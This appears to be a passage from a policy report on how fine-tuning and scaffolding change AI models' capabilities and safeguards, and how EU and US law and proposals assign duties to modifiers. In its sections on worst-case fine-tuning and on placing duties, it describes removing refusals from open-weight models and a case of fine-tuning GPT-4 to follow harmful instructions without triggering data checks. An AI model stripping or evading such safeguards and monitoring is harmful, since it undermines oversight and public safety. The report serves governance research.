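| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| A scaffold in which copies of the model share out a task | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
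| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute, which is a problem for laws that use training compute as a threshold. Some methods instead need more compute to run the model, but this hardly deters someone who needs only a few answers.

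Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other people's published results and ran no experiments of their own. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates informative as a group. Many of the gains are narrow, since a calculator helps with arithmetic and little else, whereas more training compute tends to improve a model at most things. Nobody knew how far the gains would add up when combined. The survey suggested a "safety buffer", in which a developer applies protective measures before a model reaches the level considered hazardous, because later enhancements might push it past that level.

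### Scaffolds on the ARC puzzles

More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles published by the ARC Prize organisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of 2025. In a refinement loop, a program uses feedback to improve its answer to each task step by step. Outsiders can build one around a commercial model.

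In February 2026, ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9 percent for a scaffold by one independent researcher. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how it works. For each puzzle, the scaffold collects up to 29 attempts, 21 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 Preview and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts start from text, others start from a picture of the grids, and some consist of writing a program. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning from all the attempts, and each chooses the two most likely answers, which is the number of guesses allowed per puzzle.

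| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Land's scaffold | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 |

Land also compares his result with a score of 54.0 percent for "Gemini 3 Pro", but ARC Prize attributes that score to a scaffold that another company, Poetiq, built around the model. Poetiq's system cost about $30 a puzzle. Land lists no score for Gemini 3 Pro by itself.

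The scaffold scored 20 points higher than the best model inside it, at about 20 times the cost. Land blames part of the cost on failed requests to OpenAI's servers. Most of the improvement probably came from the number and variety of attempts. On a public set of 167 test grids, the scaffold would have solved only seven fewer if it had chosen the most common answer instead of consulting the judges.

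Land did no training and had no access to the models' weights. He published the code, and a full run on the public set costs roughly $2,400, so a determined amateur could repeat the work. He expects the advantage to shrink as single models improve. It is unclear how well such gains carry over to ordinary work. When Poetiq claimed 75 percent with its scaffold for GPT-5.2, one observer objected that the approach was specific to these puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

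The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar games that come without instructions. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received very different scores on it with two scaffolds (Buntz 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard scaffold, which lets a model select notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9 percent in a scaffold that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The first run cost $26,000 and the second $19,000.

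The scaffold mattered more than the model's reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the second scaffold with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also admits that it compared the 99.9 percent with an older model's 7.8 percent without mentioning that the older model had used the standard scaffold.

The features that made the difference were OpenAI's own, so the gap shows how large a scaffold effect can be but not how much an outsider can add. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The result does imply that an outsider whose scaffold omits such features can make a model look and perform much worse than its developer's tests suggest.

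### Swapping one working scaffold for another

Researchers often call a complete scaffold a "harness", and several have compared harnesses while keeping the model fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, the older GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 percent on coding tasks, depending on the harness. The highest score came from Agentless, a deliberately simple scaffold, and the survey found that complexity does not predict how well a scaffold works.

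Some of these gaps may be chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that most such comparisons ran each combination of model and harness once, although ten runs of the same set-up can differ by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three harnesses on repairing real software, then repeated runs with nothing changed. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool. The other two, Claude Code and OpenCode, are full products with many tools and long built-in instructions.

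No harness led consistently. Where Liu and Han had enough tasks to estimate the differences between harnesses closely, eight of the twelve differences were within 5 points. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness.

OpenCode was an exception in both directions. It trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not continue answers that hit a length limit, but it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. Liu and Han also cite research in which models fine-tuned on records of one harness at work lost as much as 29 points in a different harness. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own scaffold may therefore have evidence that applies only to that model and scaffold used together.

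Outside coding, the effect of a scaffold also depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found this on scientific workflows, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), which tested the DeepSeek family, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest model, helped the middling ones more, and gave almost nothing to the strongest, which scored 34.3 percent with it and 33.7 percent with mini-SWE-agent. The paper suggests a threshold effect, in which very weak models may be unable to use a complex scaffold and very strong ones may not need it.

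The small differences between working harnesses suggest that a simple scaffold provides most of the benefit on these tasks, so extra capability need not take much engineering. They don't show that scaffolding adds little, because even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run commands, and without that ability the model could not repair software at all.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

A developer can test how dangerous others could make an open-weight model by trying the modifications before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with the company's gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They made a version that no longer refused requests, then trained it further on biology and, separately,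 on 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing, but the altered model still scored worse than o3, an earlier closed model from OpenAI, on every internal biology test except one, where it led by one point. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

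Fine-tuning improved cybersecurity performance only slightly. Scores on professional-level challenges rose, but within the margin of error. In simulated attacks on a computer network, every model failed every exercise unless the researchers gave it hints. Other training methods and a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its scores. Most of its failures were general, such as mishandling time limits.

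OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded the altered model stayed below the "High" level in both fields. A model at that level in biology could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The finding contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This is the most direct evidence on the worst case, but it came from a company testing a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data were small and their scaffolds simple, and that others have done better with scaffolds that delegate parts of a task. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it is. The result covers only one model, from August 2025. They warn that, at the current rate of progress, even small open models could reach the "High"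 level.

One plausible reason the gains were smaller than in the 2023 survey is that gpt-oss had already gone through extensive training of the kind the researchers later added, including training to use a web browser. Developers now do much of what Davidson and colleagues counted as enhancement, so modifiers have less to gain from the same methods.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Anyone with an open-weight model can cheaply remove the safeguards trained into it. Accidental losses of these safeguards, like the one Williams and colleagues cited, also appear in other experiments.

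Researchers usually measure the loss of safe behaviour by the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which this share rose sharply after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content, sometimes reaching its maximum after about 100 training examples. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), two small open models fine-tuned on school-level maths problems lost a substantial part of their safe behaviour, though less than models fine-tuned on harmful data. The paper's own fine-tuning method preserved much more of that behaviour and still gave competitive maths scores. A careful modifier may therefore be able to avoid much of the damage, at least in small models.

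Explanations differ for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes one view, that safety training is shallow and changes only a small part of the model, so later training on almost anything can disturb it. If that is right, someone modifying a model cannot judge the danger by whether the training data look harmless.

Scaffolding can also change how well a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) put four models through 156 cases on banking conduct rules in each of five harnesses, or scaffolds. One model handled 93.6 percent of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1 percent when the model had to search for the bank's policy. The harness had a clear effect on two of the models and none on a third. When results were averaged over all four models, the harnesses differed by less than 5 points,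 so testing only the average would have hidden the larger differences in individual models.

Testing one altered model may also reveal little about the next one made in the same way. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) fine-tuned nine models to detect false answers, using four quantities of training data. They repeated each of the 36 combinations 59 times, changing only the random choices made in training. In one combination, most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several were close to guessing. A detector that fails this way may flag nothing, and a user could mistake that for an absence of false answers.

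A few successful runs are weak evidence that a method is reliable. A method that fails 5 percent of the time has a 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5 percent, chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. It therefore takes about 59 runs without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found none that gave a failure rate. Their experiments measured accuracy, not safeguards, but a company that retrains a model for each customer also learns little about how often any property fails if it checks that property only once.

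Test results for one model apply to an exact copy of it, but rerunning the same training method with identical instructions does not produce an exact copy.

### Tracing harm to a modified model

These experiments measure test scores, refusals or compliance in preset cases. None tracks a modified model in real use and links a theft, an injury or an attack to the modification. They show that a change can make a model more capable or less safe, but not how often such changes lead to harm.

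Harm from modified models would be hard to trace even if it were common. The investigators of Swissair 111 had the entertainment system's cables and its certificate. An altered open-weight model on a private computer may leave no physical evidence or record. An investigator who found the model would still have to work out whether the original, or another model, would have given the same help. The absence of traced cases is therefore weak evidence that modification is harmless, and it doesn't support any estimate of how much harm modification does.

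Developers who keep the weights on their own servers can look for misuse in the requests they receive. But a scaffold can combine models from several companies, so some developers see only part of what it does. In Land's scaffold, the Google and Anthropic models only produced their own attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also read the reasoning behind all the other attempts.

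## Rules and proposals for people who modify AI models

People who fine-tune or scaffold another company's AI model rarely take on any of that company's legal duties. The European Union has the most detailed rules on when they do, based mainly on how much computing power the change used. Researchers have proposed basing the rules on how the change affects risk instead, or at least requiring that changes be recorded.

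### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name. Under the Act's recitals, fine-tuning can create a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the modifier becomes that model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

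Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and other people want to change it:

| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10^25 |
| Threshold for a modifier (one third) | 2 × 10^25 |
| Fallback threshold if the modifier cannot find out the original figure | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning that uses 0.1% of the original compute | 6 × 10^22 |
| Scaffolding | 0 |

The fine-tuning in this example uses less than 1/300 of the threshold amount of compute, although Toolformer made large gains on some tests after a run of about that relative size. Scaffolding uses no training compute, so it can never reach the threshold, however much it improves what the model can do.

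Modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it use a fallback threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. For other general-purpose models it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. These figures are almost always lower than the true threshold, so modifiers have little to gain from not knowing the original compute.

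The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of data. Fine-tuning a large model therefore takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same examples. A fixed limit could apply to the person modifying the large model but not to the person modifying the small one, even if both had done the same thing.

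This approach gives an odd result for the largest models. A company could use 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model in the example and stay below the threshold. If it trained a new model with that much compute, the Act would presume that the model posed systemic risk.

### Why the Commission set it so high

The European Commission set a high threshold so that most people who build on existing models would not take on a provider's duties. In its published answers to common questions, it says this lets the vast majority of developers innovate without an excessive burden. Few modifications may meet the threshold today, and the Commission calls it forward-looking and open to revision.

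The Commission also justifies the threshold in the guidelines by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess that risk. This implies that the original developer remains responsible for anticipating smaller changes. That is reasonable when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can watch how customers fine-tune the model. The developer of an open-weight model can foresee that someone will remove its safeguards, but cannot stop them after release.

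It is unclear whether someone who makes a model much more dangerous using little compute becomes a provider. Removing the safeguards from a model with systemic risk arguably changes that risk significantly, which would make the modifier a provider under the Commission's main test. But the modification would fall below the compute indicator, which is set at one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines call the indicator only "indicative" and require a case-by-case assessment, whereas the Commission's published answers say that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third.

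The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. Until it does, a firm that stays well below the one-third threshold can expect the Commission to leave it alone, because the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to the guidelines.

### The duties of a modifier who becomes a provider

A modifier above the threshold must document only its changes and the new training data it used. It must give this information to companies that build on the modified model and, on request, to the authorities. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the new training data. A modifier based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

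If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents. This is much more work, but a company able to use a third of a frontier model's training compute could probably manage it.

The Act exempts free and open-source models from most documentation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce all of these duties with fines since August 2026.

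When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's API, the customer supplies the data but the developer keeps the weights. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model. A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model, if it builds the model into a product sold in the EU and the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market.

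### Modifying a high-risk system

A separate rule, Article 25 of the AI Act, applies to AI systems, meaning a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act reserves its strictest rules on systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and education, and most of those duties fall on the system's provider. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes three ways in which another company can become the provider:

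- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.
- It uses a general-purpose AI for a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment.

Under the Act, a modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its own assessment of the system and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition does not depend on compute, so scaffolding can count. A staffing agency that gives a general chatbot access to job applications and has it rank the candidates may become the provider of a high-risk system without training anything. But someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result for general use has not obviously created a high-risk system, so Article 25 does little about the loss of the safeguards that matter most against weapons or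 cyberattacks.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes tactics for avoiding these duties that obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. A company using a high-risk system could steer the model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system, even if the effect was the same. The original provider could define the system's intended purpose so narrowly that ordinary customers change the purpose and take over the provider's duties. A developer could also market an educational product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because the Act's requirements are lighter for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems.

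These tactics are predictions. Yew and colleagues found little evidence of companies using them yet, which is unsurprising because the law was only beginning to apply. But there is an incentive to use them, since Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems or models and add up to 17 percent to development costs. The argument about prompts is weaker than it looks, because the law defines a substantial modification by its effect on the system's compliance and purpose, not by the technique used.

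### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by calling part of the training a modification.

SB 53's duties apply to people who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. A start-up that spends 6 × 10^22 FLOP fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer, even if it removes every safeguard. The original developer must publish a new report when it deploys a substantially modified version of its own model, but it has no such duty for someone else's modified version.

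SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, dealt with modifiers much more directly. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so would have become a developer. Smaller fine-tunes would have counted as "covered model derivatives", as would models combined with other software, such as scaffolding. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing catastrophic harm.

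SB 1047 would thus have made someone responsible for almost every modification. Developers of open-weight models objected that they would have to answer for changes they could not control. This was a fair objection to a duty that continued after release, but a less convincing one to testing, before release, what a cheap modification could do. Newsom made a different objection in his veto message, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. A fine-tuned version of a model below the bill's threshold would be one such model.

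The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A model distilled from a frontier model would have counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled one would have had none. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

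### Three places to put the duty

The existing laws mostly make the original developer, or nobody, responsible for small modifications. Williams and colleagues compare three ways to change this, which a government could combine.

A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, update the original documentation, test the changed model, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without going through the original developer. But a modifier may not know how the base model works, and may not have enough access to test or repair it.

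Regulators could instead require the original developer to limit how others modify its model. The developer would test how far modifications could raise the risk and leave a margin of safety. It could also check customers' identities, monitor fine-tuning through its API and cut off anyone who trains the model on, for example, data about biological weapons. Some developers already do parts of this. But monitoring can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions without triggering checks on the training data. Most of these controls are also impractical for open-weight models. And a developer that faces penalties for other people's changes has a reason to forbid modification altogether, which would hurt competitors and legitimate users.

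The last possibility is to add no new rules and rely on guidance and ordinary negligence law. This costs little and covers harms that nobody predicted. However, a victim would have to prove that a particular developer or modifier was careless and that this caused the harm, which is difficult without inside knowledge of the model.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments take these steps in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance now and, when they regulate original developers, require them to account for likely modifications. They should impose duties on modifiers only if modified models still cause enough harm. This order keeps the burden low, but harm from modified models is so hard to trace that the evidence for those duties may never appear.

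### A screening test for modifiers

For the point at which duties on modifiers become necessary, Williams and colleagues sketch a test that asks up to three questions:

1. Does the law already regulate the base model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the modifier has duties.
3. Does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk? If so, the modifier also has duties.

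Regulators could say what counts as a reason for the third question, such as a warning from the original developer against that kind of change, a large improvement at tasks in a dangerous field, or a large amount of compute used for the change. For compute, Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a high figure, such as 10 percent of the threshold that brings a base model under regulation. If that threshold were 10^25 FLOP, the figure would be 10^24 FLOP.

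A modifier with duties would have to register with the authority, describing the base model, the changes and the intended use. The modifier would then have to show either that the change has not raised the risk to an unacceptable level, or that new measures, such as extra safeguards or keeping the model in a restricted environment, deal with the risk. The modifier could often rely on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If that argument still holds after the change, the modifier would have little new work to do.

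This test gives a very different result from the EU's for the fine-tuning run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The modifier has duties under the second question if the run is meant to remove the model's refusals, however little compute it used, but probably has none if the run adapts the model to summarise legal contracts.

The test works less well for accidents, because someone who weakens a model's safeguards without noticing has not "knowingly" altered anything. The third question helps only if somebody has warned the modifier. The original developer could solve much of this problem by publishing a short set of requests that its model should refuse, which modifiers could run before and after their changes. In their voluntary guidance, Williams and colleagues similarly suggest that developers supply or recommend ways to test modified models.

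People who intend to cause harm will not register, but the requirement could still help authorities act against them before an attack. An authority would need to show only that someone had removed the safeguards from a regulated model without registering.

### Shared testing of the base and modified models

Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, want the original developer and the modifier to share the work of compliance. Their paper *The regulation of fine-tuning* combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a review of whether a modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. A modification that uses little compute could therefore still count as substantial if its consequences are serious.

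In one of their examples, a company connects a language model to its maintenance manuals so that workers can ask it questions. Some of the manuals are out of date, and a worker who follows the answers could get hurt. The danger comes entirely from the documents. Because the modification uses no training compute, a rule based on compute alone would not cover it.

Hacker and Holweg propose that the original developer test the base model with standard benchmarks and publish the results. The modifier would then test the changed model in the setting where people will use it. To decide what to test, the modifier can use failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and ease of detection. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and simpler compliance options for small firms.

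The original developer would keep a copy of the base model so that investigators could compare the two after something went wrong. If only the modified model gave a dangerous answer under the same test conditions, Hacker and Holweg would reasonably attribute the fault to the modification. But the same model can answer one question in different ways, so investigators would need to repeat the test many times.

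Some failures have two causes. If a modifier removes a model's refusals and the modified model then explains how to make a weapon, the base model would pass the same test by refusing, even though it already had the dangerous knowledge. Comparing the two models shows that the modifier removed the safeguard, but it does not settle how much responsibility belongs to the company that trained the base model with that knowledge and released its weights.

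Hacker and Holweg would apply the same definition of a substantial modification to compensation claims. A company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act would also become a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products. Small firms would still be liable even if they had simpler paperwork. A single definition would prevent a company from being a provider under one law and a mere user under the other, but a mistake in the definition would then affect both laws. If both used the Commission's one-third indicator, hardly any modifier would count as a manufacturer.

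### Records that travel with a modified model

Several of these proposals assume that a modifier can find out what happened to a model earlier. On Hugging Face, that information is usually in a model card, a page describing how the developer trained a model, what it is for and how well it performs. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on the site in January 2026:

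| What the model had | Models out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 |
| Information specific to safety | 376 |
| An explicit licence | 425 |
| A policy on acceptable uses | 106 |

The safety figure probably overstates the quality of the documentation, because much of the analysis searched for safety-related words, which also appear in vague disclaimers. Chae and colleagues found that many safety sections warned of harmful content without explaining what anyone had tested. More popular models did not have better documentation.

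Cards also tend to leave out which earlier models were used to build a new one. A model trained on an older model's text, or distilled from a larger model, may inherit that model's refusal behaviour, and someone who downloads it cannot tell where the behaviour came from. Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" that would list the earlier models and synthetic data that shaped a model, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it responded to realistic attempts at misuse.

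They would also change the licences. More than 60 percent of the models in their sample use permissive open-source licences, which let people use and alter a model for almost any purpose and so weaken any separate policy against dangerous uses. They propose instead a version of the widely used Apache licence with the acceptable-use policy attached. A developer using it could still qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, since the Commission accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety.

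Keeping the record attached to the model is harder, because a model card can disappear or go out of date each time someone modifies a model and publishes the result. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable records, digital signatures and hosting sites that automatically copy a model's ancestry to each new version, but they leave these for future work. A signature would show who wrote a record and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether the record was true.

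Choi and colleagues propose recording how reliable the modification process is on a "recipe card" for a particular combination of base model, data and training method. The card lists the score a model must reach, the accepted failure rate, and who chose both. It also lists how many times the developer ran the training, including discarded runs, and how many results fell short. These numbers are used to calculate an upper limit on the likely failure rate, which the card includes. If there were too few runs to support the claimed rate, the card must show that.

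Such a card would suit a company that retrains a model for each customer, because the company sees every run while the customer sees only one result. The same format could record how often fine-tuning damages a model's refusals. The main drawback is that results on one task are weak evidence about another. In the experiments, a method that never failed on one task failed in most runs when adapted to a related task, so each new set of data may need its own card and possibly dozens of training runs.

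### Cost, numbers and open research

Small companies do much of the useful work of adapting models to hospitals, banks and factories, and a fixed compliance cost hurts them more than it hurts the original developers. Williams and colleagues warn that some would leave the market and others would ignore the rules. They also expect a shortage of people who can write a good safety case, so requiring more safety cases could lower their average quality. However, *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guide on the unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls the duties on providers of general-purpose models manageable. Both views can be right, because the EU requires only documentation from most modifiers who cross its threshold. The objection is strong against mandatory testing but fairly weak against record-keeping.

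Even narrow rules are hard to apply because so many people modify models. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from just over 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Most modifiers would have no duties under the screening test, but each would have to apply the test to find out. The regulator would also have to search hundreds of thousands of public models, and an unknown number of private ones, for the few whose modifiers should have registered. Chae and colleagues would give hosting sites part of this work by having them take down models repeatedly linked to misuse. This might work for public models, but it would not cover private ones.

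Researchers have a more specific worry, because studying a model's safeguards often means removing them, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. Under the screening test, an academic who did the same to a regulated model would have to register, but could meet the safety requirement by keeping the altered model in a restricted environment. Publishing its weights so that others could check the work would be much harder to justify. Chae and colleagues answer that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty for researchers. This argument is persuasive for documentation requirements, since good researchers largely produce documentation anyway, but less persuasive for a duty to describe unfinished, unpublished work to a regulator.

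Documentation may also fail in practice because people don't read it or fill it in carelessly. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, but they reply that the readers of model cards are technical specialists, which is true of many of them. The people who fill in the cards may be the bigger problem. In a random sample of fine-tuned models, Choi and colleagues found that about half of the cards used a template that the training software fills in by itself. Modifiers therefore seem most likely to record what takes no effort, such as the name of the base model, the settings and the score from a single run. Software could add the compute used and the results of a standard refusal test to the same template, and a rule requiring those entries would place little burden on modifiers.

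## Which mechanisms could work for modified AI models

A standard refusal test on every model card would help show which modified models had lost their safeguards, but someone would still need the power to act on the results. Aviation, firearms, emissions and vehicle safety law grant that power in different ways. The table compares these four areas of law and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models on the same five questions.

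| Regime | What triggers a review? | Who must apply? | What must the altered product meet? | Who answers for it afterwards? | How do unsubmitted changes come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | A major change, judged by its effect | Whoever wants to make the change | The FAA's chosen mix of old and new rules, applied to the whole altered aircraft | The approval holder; the installer for compatibility | Aircraft records and inspections |
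| Gun conversion devices (US) | Nothing; the part is illegal | Nobody can | No standard exists | Anyone who has or transfers one | Seizures and guns recovered from crimes |
| Easily converted pistols (California) | Redesign of a listed pistol | The pistol's maker | The convertible feature must go; older listing rules still apply | Dealers for sales; makers for "reasonable controls" | Checks on licensed dealers |
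| Vehicle emissions (US) | Federally, nothing in advance; in California, most add-on parts | The part's maker, in California | The limits on the vehicle's own label | Sellers, installers and owners | Investigations of sellers; state inspections |
| Vehicle safety (US) | Nothing in advance; builders and alterers certify their own work | Nobody | Federal safety standards | The firm that finished or altered the vehicle | Crash reports and the agency's own tests |
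| General-purpose AI models (EU) | A significant change, mainly indicated by training compute | Nobody; the modifier takes on a provider's duties | No technical standard; duties to document and, for some models, assess risk | The modifier above the threshold | No equivalent of aircraft records |

Regimes that review modifications usually regulate businesses that officials can find. The FAA deals with certificate holders, and California's air regulator deals with parts manufacturers. The bans on conversion devices and emissions tampering also cover private owners, and the authorities know least about what those owners do.

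The regimes differ most in whether a careful modifier can make the change lawfully. Nobody can get a firearm conversion device approved, however well made it is, but an engine part is lawful if the vehicle stays within its emissions limits. The FAA examines the evidence before the altered aircraft enters service, while EPA and NHTSA mostly wait for a reason to investigate. Unlike all the older regimes, AI law has no fixed technical description of what the original product must or must not be. Even a carmaker that certifies its own vehicles measures them against published standards.

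### Published comparisons with aviation

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues argue from aviation law, where approval covers the whole altered aircraft and minor changes are treated more lightly. They conclude that somebody should evaluate a modified model in context to confirm that it is still safe to use. They add that major updates could trigger a full re-evaluation, while minor ones might need little or no oversight.

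They simplify when they write that any actor who wants to modify a certified aircraft, such as "the manufacturer or a third-party company", must obtain an STC. A manufacturer that holds the type certificate can amend it instead, as Boeing did for the 737 MAX-7, and a minor change needs neither an STC nor an amended certificate. Only people who do not hold the original approval have to use the STC route, so its closest AI equivalent would be a duty on outside modifiers. A developer that updates its own model would instead revise its own safety documents.

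Other published comparisons are narrower. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) accepts the aviation analogy only in a "strictly functional sense". High-risk systems tend to need certification, continuous monitoring, investigation of failures and updated standards. Neither a ban nor unrestricted release provides these. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also examines aviation certification for lessons about AI governance.

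Williams and colleagues do not extend the comparison to firearms, emissions or unfinished vehicles. The parallels with those regimes below and the judgments about each mechanism are inferences from the cases, except where a source is named.

Whether a mechanism could work depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, so each mechanism needs a separate verdict for three situations. In hosted fine-tuning, a third party fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers. In a hosted scaffold, a customer's scaffold calls a model on those servers. With private weights, somebody alters an open-weight model on their own machine.

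### Approving the altered model as a whole

The FAA can approve an altered aircraft because it has written standards the aircraft must meet and receives few enough applications to examine each one. Even so, a shortage of reviewers reportedly delayed Mammoth's freighter.

AI regulators have no such standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts AI regulation with DO-178, the aviation standard for airborne software, which requires developers to document a fully traceable process. Ordinary code behaves predictably, so engineers can check it against exact requirements. A neural network gives statistical results, and AI regulation has no verifiable risk threshold to compare them with.

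A regulator could ask instead whether the change has made the model less safe. Williams and colleagues suggest this by analogy with generic medicines, whose makers must show that a copy matches the original in several respects, including its active ingredient and strength. A modifier could show that its model does as well as the base model on safety tests. This is practical, but it resembles the comparison that failed for the converted 747s, where Hayes matched its design to an approved one and missed an important difference. The base model may also have been unsafe.

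AI has an advantage over the other products in this report because an approval could identify a model by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters the file. But the approval would cover only that file, not another one produced by the same fine-tuning method.

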